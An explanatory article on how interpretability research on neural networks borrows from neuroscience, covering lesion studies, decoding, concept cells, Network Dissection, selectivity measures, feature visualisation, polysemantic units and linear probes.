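# Neuroscience-inspired methods for interpreting the decisions of neural networks

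## How is the work of the brain divided among its parts?

Interpretability research tries to explain why an artificial neural network produces its outputs. The network learns its behaviour from examples, so nobody can trace an output to rules that a programmer wrote. Neuroscientists have worked on a similar problem since the nineteenth century, trying to explain how a mass of simple connected cells produces behaviour. They have studied which abilities brain damage destroys, located the regions that serve a function, recorded single cells and decoded the joint activity of many cells. Interpretability researchers have borrowed all of these methods.

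The methods grew out of an old argument about whether each mental function has its own place in the brain or is spread across all of it. The answer matters for explanation because a researcher can describe a function more easily if it sits in one place than if it is spread over millions of cells.

### The parts of an artificial network

An artificial neural network is a long calculation that repeats one simple step many times. A *unit* takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, for instance one that turns every negative number into zero. In symbols, a unit with inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$ and a constant $b$ produces

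$$a = f(w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

The number $a$ is the unit's *activation* for that input. Units are arranged in *layers*, and the activations of one layer serve as inputs to the next. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the outputs are close to what the trainers want. Afterwards the weights usually stay fixed, while the activations change with every input.

The last layer produces a score, or *logit*, for each possible output. Suppose an image classifier gives "cat" a logit of 6.1 and "dog" a logit of 4.0. A standard formula converts logits $z_i$ into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. If these are the only two outputs, "cat" gets a probability of about 89%. The network's *decision* is the output with the highest logit, here "cat", though the word doesn't imply deliberation. Explaining the decision means explaining why that logit was higher than the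 others.

Most language models use a design called the transformer. The model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers. This vector changes from layer to layer, and researchers call it the *residual stream*. It is a running sum: each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. (Each coordinate of such a vector also counts as a unit.)

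Two kinds of component add to the stream. An *attention head* carries information between positions in the text. For each token, it computes how much weight to give that token and each earlier one, then brings over a weighted mix of information from them. A head could, for example, bring the fact that a subject is plural to the position where the model predicts the verb. A *feed-forward layer* works on each position separately and contains many units of the kind in the formula above. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a final set of weights to get one logit for every token in its vocabulary. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can split a logit into the contributions of different components, apart from the effect of a rescaling step near the end.

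A researcher can record every activation in an artificial neural network, run the same input again and delete any weight, and no neuroscientist can do that with a human brain. But a complete record doesn't by itself explain how the network works. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the worm *C. elegans*. Biologists mapped all its neurons and the connections between them, but the map alone did not explain how the worm's nervous system produces its behaviour. They still lacked an account of which parts do what.

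### Patients who lost one ability

Until the end of the eighteenth century, scientists thought the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, was an undifferentiated organ involved in everything from arithmetic to walking. Tremblay and Brambati (2024), in *A historical perspective on the neurobiology of speech and language*, trace how patients with brain damage changed that view. In 1861 the French surgeon Paul Broca examined a man named Leborgne, who could say only "tan". Leborgne died within days, and Broca found damage in the third convolution of his frontal lobe. A few months later Broca described a second patient, Lelong, who could say only a few words and also had damage at the front of the brain. Both men still understood speech and had intact intelligence.

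In 1874 the German physician Carl Wernicke described patients with the opposite problem. They could speak but did not understand language, although their intelligence too was intact. Wernicke tied this disorder to the temporal lobe, at the side of the brain, and proposed the first general model of how the brain handles language, with a frontal centre for articulate speech, a temporal centre for comprehension, and a bundle of fibres connecting them.

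Inferring what a brain region does from the effects of damage to it is less secure than these cases suggest. Leborgne had lost his speech in 1839, according to *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M*, and his condition worsened over 21 years in hospital until he was paralysed on one side. The damage Broca saw in 1861 may have been much larger than the damage that first took away Leborgne's speech. Almost 150 years later, a re-examination of both patients' brains showed that the lesions extended well beyond the third frontal convolution.

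A second error, made much later, was to look only at what damage people with a symptom share, without also examining how likely that damage is to cause the symptom. Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev (2024) describe the case in *The language network as a natural kind within the broader landscape*. The neuropsychologist Nina Dronkers studied stroke patients who had trouble articulating words and found that the only damage they all shared was in the insula, a fold of cortex near Broca's area. This led to the claim that the insula, not Broca's area, controls articulation. Hillis and colleagues objected that Dronkers had not examined how likely insular damage is to cause the symptom, and that strokes in the artery concerned very often damage the insula, whatever the symptoms. They compared patients with and without insular damage and found no link to articulation, but they did find one for Broca's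 area.

Even when damage removes ability A and spares ability B, the reason may be that A is harder, so any damage would affect it first. Neuropsychologists therefore look for a *double dissociation*, a pair of lesions of which one harms A and spares B and the other does the reverse, because a difference in difficulty cannot explain both results. For example, damage to the brain's language areas makes it difficult for people to speak and understand but leaves them able to reason, while damage to a different set of areas impairs reasoning but not language.

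### Three networks in the healthy brain

Brain imaging let researchers look for such divisions in people who had not had strokes. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, which follow the activity of nerve cells, in small blocks of tissue called voxels. To find the voxels that serve one function, experimenters use a *localiser*, which compares responses to two sets of stimuli that differ, as far as possible, only in whether they engage that function. For language, a person reads sentences and then lists of pronounceable non-words. Both are strings of letters, but only the sentences have meaning and grammar. A few minutes of scanning are enough to find the voxels that respond more to the sentences.

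Experimenters have to locate the language areas separately in each person, because their exact position, size and shape vary between people and areas with different functions lie right beside them. Most early imaging studies averaged many brains voxel by voxel, which blurred neighbouring areas together. Fedorenko and colleagues blame this averaging for part of the long confusion over whether language and thought use the same brain areas.

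Localisers of this kind pick out three networks that also matter for language models. The *language network* lies in frontal and temporal areas, on the left side in most people. It responds to speech, writing and sign language, at least twice as strongly as to any other input or task in the comparison. Arithmetic, logic puzzles, computer code and music barely engage it. The *multiple demand network*, in frontal and parietal areas on both sides, is active in many kinds of difficult task, and its activity increases with difficulty. It responds to sums whether they are written in digits or in words. The *theory of mind network*, mainly where the temporal and parietal lobes meet and along the midline, is active when people think about what someone believes or wants, whether a text or a film prompts the thought. This social reasoning can remain unimpaired even when language is severely damaged.

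Broca's area prepares the movements of speech, and it responds about as strongly to meaningless syllables as to sentences. This is close to what Broca himself proposed. The specialisation was real, but researchers later spent decades using the name too broadly, for a stretch of anatomy that contains several areas with different functions.

Imaging also has a limitation, because a region can respond during a task that does not depend on it. When people judge the meaning of pictures, their language areas respond to some degree, but patients with severe aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage, do the same task without difficulty. This lesion evidence shows that the task does not require the response, which imaging alone could not show.

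In studies that located the language areas person by person, every area of the language network handled both grammar and the meanings of words. Many linguists and neurologists had expected a separate area for each. Across 1,000 varied sentences, the responses of the network's five main areas rose and fell together, with an average correlation of about 0.67. Small injuries to the network usually heal fairly quickly, which suggests that its parts can to some extent stand in for one another.

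### Rats that lost their way

The American psychologist Karl Lashley found this kind of redundancy in the 1920s and drew a far more radical conclusion from it. He wanted to find where a rat stores a habit. *Mass Function and Equipotentiality* (Thomas, 1970) quotes his procedure. Lashley trained each rat in a maze until it made ten runs in a row without an error. Ten days later he retrained it to the same standard, then destroyed part of its cortex. After another ten days he trained the rat again, for up to 150 runs, and compared its errors with those it had made before the operation.

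Rats that had lost less than a tenth of the cortex showed no significant loss of a learned habit, wherever the damage was. For larger lesions, *Basic Neural Mechanisms in Behavior* (Lashley, 1930) reported that memory loss grew in proportion to the extent of the injury and was, within wide limits, independent of its location. Lashley concluded that memory is a property of the total mass of tissue and not of individual cells. The textbook chapter *Memory and the Equipotentiality Debate* (W. W. Norton) gives his names for the two principles: *equipotentiality*, the capacity of any intact part to take over from a destroyed one, and *mass action*, the decline of performance in proportion to the amount of tissue lost.

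The Dutch physiologist Frederik Buytendijk repeated the experiments in 1931, and *Analysis and/or Interpretation in Neurophysiology* (Gruevska, 2022) describes his doubts about them. A rat's brain is so small that the hot instrument used for the surgery could kill tissue well outside the visible wound. If it did, nobody could tell which damage caused which symptom, and the experiment could neither prove nor refute localisation.

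Thomas later reanalyzed Lashley's figures, grouping the rats by where their brains were damaged. Among those that had lost between 11.6% and 14.9% of the cortex, five had damage in the parietal and occipital region, towards the back of the brain, and they made significantly more errors after surgery. Four others had little or no damage there, and their errors did not change significantly. So location mattered, though the groups were very small. Size mattered as well, since rats with lesions of under 5% in that region showed no loss in performance.

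A brain with fully localised functions could also produce Lashley's result. A rat in a maze uses touch, smell, hearing and sight. If each sense contributes a small part of the habit in a different place, a larger lesion removes more parts and causes a greater loss. This seems the simplest explanation. Lashley's own views were less extreme than his reputation suggests. In *Studies of Cerebral Function in Learning*, Lashley and Wiley acknowledged that some abilities depend on one area in an all-or-nothing way. By 1950, his final position was that memories spread out *within* functional areas of the cortex, according to *Fifty years since Lashley's In search of the Engram* (2001).

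### Reading a category from a pattern

Lesions are a crude way to find out whether information is spread over many cells. Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues looked for this directly in *Distributed and Overlapping Representations of Faces and Objects in Ventral Temporal Cortex* (2001). They scanned six people who were viewing pictures from eight categories: faces, cats, houses, chairs, scissors, shoes, bottles and nonsense images. Earlier imaging had found a patch on the underside of the temporal lobe that responds most to faces, and another that responds most to places, but it was unclear whether the rest of this cortex also contained information about what the person saw.

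The experimenters divided each person's scans into two halves, the even-numbered and the odd-numbered runs. Each half gave them one pattern per category, with one number per voxel. They then compared the patterns in pairs. If the chair pattern from the even runs correlated better with the chair pattern from the odd runs than with the shoe pattern, the comparison counted as a correct identification. The identifications were correct in 96% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

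For each pair of categories, the experimenters then removed every voxel that responded most strongly to either one and repeated the comparison with the rest. Accuracy fell only to 94%. Even inside the small region that responded most to faces, the pattern identified the category in 83% of comparisons, and it did better than chance for every category except shoes. Weak responses, in voxels that responded most to other categories, contained almost as much information about the category as the strong ones did. In data from an earlier experiment, patterns for photographs also matched patterns for line drawings of the same kind of object, so brightness and contrast don't explain the result.

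The Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Breakthroughs in cognitive neuroscience* counts this as the first demonstration of multivariate pattern analysis, which decodes what a person perceives from a whole pattern of activity. It is less clear what the result proves about the brain's organisation. Haxby and colleagues conceded that it leaves unexplained why some patients lose only the ability to recognise faces if information about faces is everywhere in this cortex. Cowell and Cottrell, in *A Cautionary Tale for fMRI Interpretation*, trained an artificial network on six of the picture categories and applied the same kind of analysis to its activations. The results agreed with both Haxby's study and a 2002 study that seemed to contradict it. A single system can evidently produce the findings that two camps had each claimed as support for their own theory. Moreover, even if an experimenter can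 decode a pattern, the rest of the brain may not use it.

### Cells for edges and cells for actresses

Single-cell recording gives the most detailed view, and its early results supported the idea that individual cells have specific jobs. In the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel used fine electrodes to record from cells in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats while projecting spots and bars of light onto a screen. Many cells responded weakly or not at all to a spot but fired briskly at a bar, and only when the bar lay at a certain angle in a certain part of the visual field. Hubel and Wiesel proposed that such a cell adds up the signals from a row of earlier cells that respond to spots, so it responds most to a bar along that row. This gave them both a description of what the cell detects and a wiring scheme that would make it do so, a combination that many interpretability researchers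 still aim for.

In the 1960s the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin imagined a "grandmother cell" that would respond only to one's own grandmother. For decades the idea was mostly a joke. Then Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) reported in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* that some cells in the human medial temporal lobe respond to one person across very different pictures. This region lies deep in the brain and is important for memory. The recordings came from epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in place for medical reasons. The most famous cell fired at seven different photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston and not at 80 pictures of other people and places, as *Toward Reflective Spiking Neural Networks Exploiting Memristive Devices* recounts. Other cells of this type also respond to a person's written or spoken name. Neuroscientists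 now call them *concept cells*.

Rodrigo Quian Quiroga does not think these cells are grandmother cells, at least in the original sense of one cell for one concept. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* reports that the Aniston cell also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*, but not to a picture of Aniston beside Brad Pitt. An electrode picks up only a handful of cells out of many millions, and the patient sees fewer than a hundred pictures, so if only one cell stood for Aniston, the experimenters would almost certainly have missed it. The review *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* reports that such a cell responds to 1–3% of pictures on average, and infers that a small group of cells stands for each concept.

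A commentary on *The Value of Failure in Science*, a history of the grandmother-cell idea, rejects the distinction between concept cells and grandmother cells because, in both cases, an observer can state what a single cell's firing means. Much of this disagreement is about how to define a grandmother cell. Concept cells come close to qualifying if the definition only requires that an observer can tell from a cell's firing who is in the picture, but they don't qualify if the cell must be the only one for that person and respond to nobody else.

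### Two kinds of code, and two senses of "local"

The terms for these differences come from early work on artificial networks. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) defines a *local code* as a scheme with one unit for each thing. In a *distributed code*, a pattern over many units represents each thing, and each unit helps represent many things. A grandmother cell would be a local code, and the patterns in Haxby's experiment look like a distributed one.

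Eight units that can each be on or off can represent eight things in a local code, with one unit for each thing, or $2^8 = 256$ things in a distributed code that uses every pattern. Concept cells fall between the two. If exactly two of the eight units are on for each thing, the units can represent 28 things. A local code is easier to read because one unit is enough to identify what is present, but losing that unit erases the representation entirely. Losing a unit in the distributed code slightly degrades the representations of many things, much as Lashley's small lesions left the habit in place. The choice of code also affects how well a network handles new cases.

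Distributed codes are compatible with localisation. Hinton and colleagues expected a brain or network to have separate modules for very different kinds of thing, such as mental images and sentence structures, with a distributed code inside each module. They called such representations "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". The modern picture of language fits this well, since the language network has its own place in the brain and its parts all share the same work. The dispute between Broca's followers and Lashley's was therefore partly about scale.

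The word "local" has another, unrelated sense in interpretability. A *local explanation* holds for one input or for inputs close to it, for example that a review was classified as positive because it contains the word "superb". A *global explanation* is meant to hold for all of a network's inputs, such as a rule specifying which words count towards a positive verdict and by how much. Local and distributed codes differ in how a network represents things, while local and global explanations differ in how many cases they cover. A network with a thoroughly distributed code can still have a good local explanation for one of its decisions, and a global explanation may include a unit that stands for a single thing.

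Each of the brain findings has a counterpart among the methods for artificial networks.

| Finding in the brain | Method for artificial networks |
|---|---|
| Single cells respond to edges at one angle, or to one person | Measure the *selectivity* of single units: how much more strongly each responds to one kind of input than to others |
| A pattern over many voxels identifies the category of a picture, even without the most responsive voxels | Train a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a property from the activations of many units |
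| Damage removes speech or comprehension and spares other abilities; in rats, the size of the damage matters | *Lesion* a network (machine-learning papers say *ablation*): remove or replace chosen units or weights and see what behaviour changes |
| Damage to one set of areas harms language and spares reasoning, and damage to another does the reverse | Look for a *double dissociation* between two sets of units |
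| Contrasts between stimuli pick out the language, multiple demand and theory of mind networks | Use a *localiser* to pick out the units that serve one function |

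## Can single units explain what a network decides?

A high activation in the "cat" unit of an image classifier's last layer shows what the network decided, but not why. Nobody assigned meanings to the units in the middle of the network, so it is harder to tell whether they also stand for things a person can name. If they do, a researcher could explain a decision by listing the units that raised the winning logit and what each responds to.

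Most of this research used *convolutional networks*, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image. This produces an *activation map*, a grid of activations that are high wherever a certain pattern occurs. Researchers usually treat the whole map as the output of one unit and average it when they need a single number. Many of the networks were trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

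### Finding what excites a unit

Hubel and Wiesel had to try one stimulus after another until a cell fired. A researcher studying an artificial network can run the whole training set through it and keep the images that excite a unit most. But things in photographs tend to occur together, which makes these images hard to interpret. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, give the example of a unit sensitive to feathers. Its top images would probably show birds, so a viewer could not tell whether the unit responds to the feathers, the beaks or the blue sky.

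*Activation maximisation*, also called feature visualisation, gets around this by constructing an image. A program starts from random noise and computes the gradient, which tells it how much the unit's activation $a(x)$ would rise or fall if each pixel of the image $x$ changed slightly. It then moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta \, \nabla_x a(x_t)$$

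Here $\eta$ is a small step size, and the program repeats the step thousands of times. In principle, the final image contains only what excites the unit, but the plain procedure tends to produce noisy patterns that people can't interpret. Researchers therefore add constraints, such as shifting and rotating the image between steps or searching only among images that a separate image generator can produce. These constraints make the pictures clearer, but they also make it uncertain how much of a picture comes from the unit rather than the constraints.

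### Network Dissection

With both methods, a person still has to look at the pictures and decide what they have in common. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced that judgement with a score. They assembled a set of images with labels for nearly 1,200 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. Most of the labels mark the exact pixels that a concept covers. The procedure for one unit has five steps:

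1. Run every image through the network and store the unit's activation map.
2. Choose a threshold that only 0.5% of the unit's activations exceed, counting every position in every image.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of its image and mark the pixels where it exceeds the threshold.
4. For each concept, compare the marked pixels $M$ with the labelled pixels $L$ over the whole image set, using the *intersection over union*:

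$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap L|}{|M \cup L|}$$

5. If the highest score is above 0.04, call the unit a detector for that concept.

A hypothetical unit might mark 100,000 pixels across all the images, while the label "bus" covers 150,000, with 20,000 in both groups. The union is 100,000 + 150,000 − 20,000 = 230,000 pixels, so the score is 20,000 / 230,000, or about 0.087. That is about twice the threshold, so the unit counts as a bus detector even though 80% of the pixels it marks do not belong to a bus. The threshold is lenient, but Bau and colleagues found that changing it altered the number of detectors without altering the ranking of the networks they compared.

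Human raters also judged the labels for units that people had already agreed on how to describe. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels, partly because the image set had few words for the simple patterns found there.

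Bau and colleagues then tested whether single units are easier to interpret than mixtures of units. The activations of a layer with 256 units define a point in a space with 256 axes, one per unit, and a mixture of units is a direction in that space. Earlier work had found that random mixtures were as easy to interpret as the units themselves. If that were generally true, a "lamp unit" would not be special, because almost any direction would seem to stand for something.

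Bau et al. (2017) took the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes and multiplied its output $f(x)$ by a random rotation matrix $Q$, so that each new coordinate mixed all 256 units. The rotation destroys no information. If $g$ is the rest of the network, undoing the rotation with $Q^T$ before applying $g$ gives exactly the same decisions, since $g(Q^T Q f(x)) = g(f(x))$. But the number of different concepts that individual coordinates detected fell by 80%, and it fell less under partial rotations.

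The units' own axes were therefore special in this network, and *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) reached the same conclusion in a longer study. The experiment also shows that a network can make identical decisions with far fewer nameable units. In ordinary training, batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales activations, also sharply reduced the number of detectors, while accuracy rose slightly from 50.0% to 50.5%.

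### The class selectivity index

A simpler measure ignores where things are in the image. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted it from neuroscience to study why some networks handle new cases better than others. For each unit they computed the mean activation for every class. With $m_1$ as the highest of these means and $m_2$ as the mean for all other classes, the *class selectivity index* is

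$$\frac{m_1 - m_2}{m_1 + m_2}$$

If the invented bus unit has a mean activation of 6.0 for buses and 1.5 for everything else, its index is 4.5 / 7.5 = 0.6. A unit that responds equally to all classes scores 0, and a unit that responds to only one class scores 1. Morcos and colleagues pointed out that a unit that carries a little information about every class gets a low score. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) used the same index in *Selectivity considered harmful* and noted the same limitation.

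Both $m_1$ and $m_2$ are averages, so a high index does not guarantee that a unit responds to every bus or only to buses.

### Are there object detectors?

In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) reported that networks trained only to classify scenes, such as kitchens and bedrooms, developed units that detect objects. For each unit, they took the 60 images that activated it most and asked people what the critical parts showed. The share that showed the same thing, such as a lamp, is the unit's *precision*, and a unit counted as a detector if its precision was above 75%.

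The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and several colleagues disputed the conclusion. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) applied several measures to the same units of AlexNet, using the 721,536 training photographs the network had classified correctly. One unit seemed to detect monarch butterflies, which appeared in 1,241 of the photographs.

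| Question about the butterfly unit | Result |
|---|---|
| How many of its 60 most exciting images show monarchs? | 59, a precision of 0.98 |
| What is its class selectivity index? | 0.92 |
| What share of all monarch pictures is among those 60? | 5% |
| What share of monarch pictures leaves it at exactly zero? | 5.8% |
| At the threshold that best separates monarchs from other images, what share of the images above it show something else? | More than 99% |

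The unit looks like an almost perfect detector in the first two results and a very poor one in the others. The last figure makes the unit look slightly worse than it is, because monarchs are so rare in the image set. Even a unit that responded to every monarch and only 1% of the other images would produce about 7,200 false alarms, nearly six for each monarch. The 5% figure is a more serious problem. The network classified all 1,241 monarchs correctly, but for 95% of them the unit's activation was below the level of its top 60 images. The unit was silent for 72 of them, so something else must have led the network to classify those images as monarchs.

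The measures disagreed just as much across whole layers. In the last hidden layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 units tested had a class selectivity index above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. Gale and colleagues also looked at the units with the best Network Dissection scores for "bus" in three other networks, and none would have passed Zhou and colleagues' test. *Selectivity in Neural Networks* (Martin, 2021) later found that the common measures cluster at the top or bottom of their range, so they can't separate moderately selective units from extremely selective ones.

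No unit in the AlexNet sample was a strict local code, meaning a unit that every picture of one class activates more than any picture of another class does. Bowers's group had found such units in small networks trained to hold several words in memory at once, and suggested that local codes keep the words from blending together. Gale, Martin and Bowers also found some in simple networks with no memory task, usually in 0–10% of the hidden units (*When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, 2018). Martin's experiments count against the memory explanation, because stronger pressure to keep items apart did not produce more highly selective units.

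Gale and colleagues concede that what counts as a "detector" is partly a matter of definition. They suggest, as one reasonable standard, that at some threshold a unit should catch more than half of a class and have more hits than false alarms. However the word is defined, a very high activation of the butterfly unit is a nearly sure sign of a monarch, but most monarchs don't produce one. The unit therefore helps explain a few decisions but is of little help with the rest. A unit's selectivity can also be a misleading guide to its role in the network. When Martin lesioned units, the most impaired class was rarely the one for which the unit was most selective.

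### The Spider-Man unit

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes units in CLIP that resemble the concept cells in the human brain. OpenAI trained CLIP on images paired with text. One unit responds to photographs of spiders, to Spider-Man in costume or in a comic, and to a picture of the word "spider". By contrast, an older image classifier had a unit for human faces that barely responded to drawings of faces. Goh and colleagues found no unit for Jennifer Aniston in CLIP, but they found one for the series *Friends* that responds to her. This is similar to the human "Aniston cell", which also fired for a co-star from the series.

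Goh and colleagues at OpenAI reported that most units in the version of CLIP they examined were "readily interpretable", based on the images that excite them most and on synthetic images. The butterfly unit would have looked just as clear on that evidence. But they also checked some units over a wider range of activations, using more than 1,500 hand-labelled images, and found that a unit can behave differently at medium and strong activations.

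One experiment connected the meaning of a unit in CLIP to the model's decisions. A unit for finance responds to piggy banks and to the characters "$$$". When researchers added such text to a picture of a dog, CLIP classified the dog as a piggy bank. The unit's description led to a correct prediction of a strange mistake, which is better evidence than a gallery of pictures that activate the unit. It doesn't prove that the unit alone caused the mistake, because the added text must have changed the activations of many other units too.

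### What people can predict from the pictures

If pictures of what excites a unit explain it, people who have seen them should be able to predict how it responds to a new image. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this with GoogLeNet, another image classifier, in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw examples of what excited a unit most and least, then chose which of two new photographs would excite it strongly. They chose correctly 82% of the time when the examples were synthetic images and 92% when they were ordinary photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. Experts in neural networks did no better than lay people.

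Ordinary photographs had been the baseline the more elaborate method was supposed to beat. But this test was easy, because the two new photographs came from opposite extremes of the unit's range.

*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) used a harder task. Participants saw two copies of a photograph that strongly excited a unit, each with a grey or coloured square covering a different part, and had to say which copy still excited the unit more. Anyone who knows what the unit responds to should see which square hides it. People without any example images were right 60% of the time, perhaps because they guessed that the main object mattered. Synthetic images, which were supposed to isolate the cause of a unit's response, raised this only to about 67%, and example photographs did equally well.

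In 2023 Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the easier kind of test on nine networks. They had some reason to hope that larger networks would be clearer, since having more units reduces the need for one unit to serve several purposes. The networks ranged from 6.8 million weights (GoogLeNet) to 89 million, and their training sets from 1 million to 400 million images. The main results came from 76,000 responses.

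Neither more weights nor more training images made units easier to interpret. With photographs as examples, people answered correctly about 80% of the time for every network. The newest designs scored slightly below GoogLeNet, but most differences between the networks were not statistically significant, so the result is stronger evidence that scale didn't help than that it did harm. Network Dissection had seemed to favour larger networks because it found detectors for more concepts in deeper ones. But that method counts concepts across a whole layer, and the count also rose when Bau and colleagues tripled the number of units in a layer. The human test instead measures how well people understand a typical unit.

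The researchers then made the choice harder for two of the networks by picking the new photographs from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations instead of the very top. They kept the same examples. Accuracy fell sharply when the examples were photographs and almost to chance when they were synthetic images. The units people understood best in the easy version were not reliably the ones they understood in the hard version. So people had learned what a unit does at its extreme, but could infer surprisingly little from this about its behaviour at slightly lower activations.

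### Descriptions without people

Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that human tests of the roughly 7,000 units in GoogLeNet alone would cost about $25,000. Automatic descriptions are much cheaper, but someone has to check whether they are right, and nobody knows the right description of a hidden unit.

In *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023) avoided the problem by testing labels on output units, whose meaning is fixed by the task. In three ImageNet classifiers, Network Dissection gave the correct class for only 19–20% of the output units, while their own method, INVERT, gave it for 73–87%. In two networks that outline objects in images, both methods were correct at least 95% of the time. Network Dissection probably did badly on the classifiers largely because it compares regions of an image, and a classifier's output unit gives only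 one number per image.

INVERT scores a label by the chance that a random image with the labelled concept excites the unit more than a random image without it. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The method can join concepts with "and", "or" and "not". For one unit it gave the label "recreational vehicle or trailer truck or garbage truck", which scored 0.96 and applies to 0.3% of the images. When Bykov and colleagues required a broader label, the best one scored 0.82. It covered 1.6% of the images, including most motor vehicles and public transport but not cars. In all four networks they examined, the labels that fitted best were usually the narrowest.

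Language models can describe units more freely, in full sentences. Researchers give one model, the explainer, a set of inputs and the unit's activations on them, and it writes a sentence about what the unit responds to. To score that sentence, they have a model use it to predict the unit's activations, then compare the predictions with the real ones. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) used this method on models that take in both images and text. It found units that respond to parts of images, to words, or to the same concept in both. The explainer correctly described one text unit that had high activations for the first word of each sentence. For the units shown in the paper, the predicted activations agree with the real ones. These examples show that a language model can describe some units well, but not how many units have an accurate short description.

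### Units with several meanings

The main obstacle for all of these methods is the *polysemantic unit*, which responds to several unrelated things. Bau and colleagues found one in GoogLeNet that responds to white ellipsoids and to jets. Such a unit differs from the Spider-Man unit, whose many triggers share a theme. When a polysemantic unit is active, a researcher has to look at the input or at other units to tell which of its meanings applies.

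The methods can also hide the fact that a unit responds to several features. If one feature activates the unit most strongly, all of the top images may show that feature. Borowski and colleagues note that researchers could miss a feature that reaches only 70% of the maximum activation. Activation maximisation also tends to produce images of a single feature, unless the program gets an extra reward for varied images. Network Dissection keeps only the best-matching concept for each unit.

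A unit can respond strongly to a second class with almost no effect on its class selectivity index. Suppose the invented bus unit belongs to a network with 1,000 equally large classes and responds to violins as strongly as to buses, with a mean of 6.0. Violins are only one of the 999 other classes, so $m_2$ rises from 1.5 to about 1.5045, and the index falls from 0.600 to 0.599.

A network can also represent a concept that has no unit of its own. OpenAI's researchers noticed that CLIP could often recognise that a photograph came from San Francisco, and sometimes even identify the neighbourhood. They searched for a San Francisco unit but found none, and they could not break the concept down into units for simpler ideas such as "California" and "city". They concluded that the information was probably in the joint activity of many units, perhaps as a direction in the space of activations.

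## How are features read from the joint activity of many units?

If CLIP has no San Francisco unit, a researcher has to look for the city in many activations at once. A *feature*, a property of the input that a network represents, often corresponds to a direction in the space of a layer's activations, and the activations lie further along that direction when the property is more pronounced. If $v$ is a vector of length 1 in that direction and $a$ is the list of the layer's $n$ activations, the strength of the feature is the dot product

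$$v \cdot a = v_1a_1 + v_2a_2 + \dots + v_na_n$$

$v$ has one non-zero entry in a local code and many in a distributed code. The space contains infinitely many directions, and nothing in the network indicates which ones it uses.

### Training a probe

In the years after Haxby's experiment, neuroscientists trained classifiers to read from brain activity what a person was seeing. They call such a classifier a decoder, and interpretability researchers call it a *probe*. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model represents, just before the verb, that the subject of a sentence is plural. The researcher labels several thousand sentences as singular or plural, runs them through the model and stores one layer's activations at that position. The model's own weights stay fixed. The probe has separate weights $w$ and a constant $b$, and it turns the activations into a probability:

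$$p(\text{plural}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot a + b)}}$$

The researcher uses most of the sentences to adjust $w$ and $b$ until these probabilities fit the labels, then measures accuracy on the rest. Repeating this for each layer shows where in the model the property becomes readable.

In a hypothetical example, a layer has two units and its trained probe has $w = (1.5, -0.5)$ and $b = -1$. A sentence with activations $(2, 1)$ gets a score of $1.5 \times 2 - 0.5 \times 1 - 1 = 1.5$, which corresponds to an 82% probability that the subject is plural.

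High accuracy can mean that the model represents the property, or only that the probe learned the task by itself. If the activations only identify the word "table", a probe with enough weights can memorise from its own training labels that "table" is a noun, even if the model has no representation of nouns. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word a random label, the same one wherever the word appears, and trained a second probe to predict it. They invented these labels after the model was trained, so the model cannot represent them, and any success must come from the probe memorising them.

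The useful score is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the random one. (Hewitt and Liang call this difference the probe's "selectivity", which is unrelated to the selectivity of a unit.) A linear probe and a probe with a hidden layer identified parts of speech about equally well, but the probe with a hidden layer was far better at predicting the random labels. Its success on the real task is therefore weaker evidence that the model represents parts of speech. This is the main reason researchers usually prefer linear probes.

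A probe can also fail because the researcher chose the wrong labels. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on lists of moves in the board game Othello and probed it for the state of each square. Linear probes did badly with the labels "black", "white" and "empty", although more complex probes did well. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) then found that linear probes work well if the labels are "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move. Labels are even harder to choose for something like deception, and He and colleagues advise researchers to ask first whether they understand a behaviour well enough to look for its mechanism.

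Even a well-controlled probe shows only that information is present. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) trained models on data in which a property, such as verb tense, was the same in every example and so could not help with the task. Probes could often still read the property from the activations. Similarly, the brain's language areas respond during picture tasks that do not depend on them.

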